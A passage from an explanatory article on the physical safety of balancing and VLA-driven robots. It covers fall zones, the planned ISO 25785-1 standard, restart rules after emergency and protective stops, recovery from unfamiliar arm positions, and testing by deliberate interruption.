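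A fall zone works even if everything on the robot fails, as long as nobody is inside, but it takes up a lot of room. A robot 1.8 metres tall can hit anything within at least that distance when it falls. If it needs two seconds to lower itself to the ground when someone walks in at 1.6 metres per second, the zone has to extend 5 metres in every direction, before adding sensor delays and the length of an outstretched arm. Nobody can work beside the robot while it is standing.

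### The planned standard for self-balancing robots

ISO is developing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for these machines. According to a project proposal from BSI, the British standards body, existing standards are not enough because ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial workplaces.

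According to ISO, the new standard will apply to industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have any number of legs, wheels and arms. The standard excludes non-industrial settings such as homes, robots that a person steers remotely, and the hazards of carrying dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid, so it wouldn't settle what a household robot should do with a hot pan. A second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into complete applications.

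In June 2026, the project was at stage 30.20, meaning ISO had started consulting its committee members on a draft. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, explains in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that a wider round of comments and voting comes next, followed by final approval. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that publication is planned for around May 2028, at the end of a 36-month schedule. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved. ISO's public summary does not include the detailed requirements, so it is too early to tell whether the standard will favour any of the four approaches.

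### Who may restart the robot

The rules for restarting depend on why the robot stopped. After an emergency stop, ISO 13850 requires a person to reset the stop deliberately, and the reset must not start the machine. Starting it takes a separate command. Techman Robot's *Safety Manual* also requires the user to confirm that no hazard remains before releasing the emergency stop button.

A protective stop, which a sensor or monitor triggers, can allow an automatic restart. OSHA accepts this after a category 2 stop if the system can confirm that nobody is still in the guarded space. In one accident OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled that the robot could continue, and the arm hit the worker.

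A learned person detector could cause the same kind of accident. If a person crouches behind the table, out of the camera's view, the detector may report an empty workspace. "No person detected" is therefore a weaker reason to restart than a clear reading from a sensor that covers the whole area and has passed its own fault checks.

Before the arm moves again, the software should discard the rest of the old action chunk, because the VLA computed it from images taken before the stop. It should also set each joint's target to the joint's current position. Otherwise, if someone has pushed a joint 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) out of place, a controller with a stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian will immediately apply 40 newton-metres to bring it back.

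### Resuming from an unfamiliar position

Even after a safe restart, the VLA may be unable to continue the task. The stop may have left the arm in a position that was rare in the VLA's training data, especially if a category 0 stop took the arm off its path. Filter corrections caused the same problem in the sponge test by Huang and colleagues.

One solution is to reset the arm to its usual starting position, which appears in many of the VLA's demonstrations. But the scene may have changed, for example if the cup has fallen over, and the path back needs its own collision check. Resetting can also be slow. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted a reset as taking ten times as long as a typical successful run.

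The robot could instead back up a short way along the path it just took. Those positions are more likely to be familiar, and stationary objects were not in the way a moment ago. The monitor still has to check for people who have moved there since. Backing up also doesn't undo what the arm has done, such as spilling water. The best related evidence comes from Römer and colleagues, whose arm finished its task much more often when it paused on its path than when a barrier filter pushed it aside. This supports staying near familiar positions, but they didn't test backing up.

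A person can judge things that the robot's sensors miss, such as whether someone is hurt, and can guide the arm back by hand. But someone has to be available, and an operator who gets dozens of requests an hour may start approving them without looking. If the robot's camera is blocked, a remote operator may be depending on that same camera.

If an arm stops because a hand crossed its path, a reasonable first choice is to wait and then continue. If the path stays blocked, the arm can back up and try again. After any contact, dropped object or unexplained fault, it should wait for a person. Automatic retries also need a limit, because each one makes it more likely that the monitor will approve something dangerous by mistake.

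Developers can test these responses by interrupting the robot mid-task. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends choosing random moments to withdraw the robot's permission to act, then comparing its behaviour with the approved plan. Random stops can miss short but dangerous moments. If a pan is tilted for one second of a 20-second task, a single random stop has a 5% chance of hitting that second, and it takes about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Developers should therefore also stop the robot deliberately while it is pouring, handing something over or standing on one leg.
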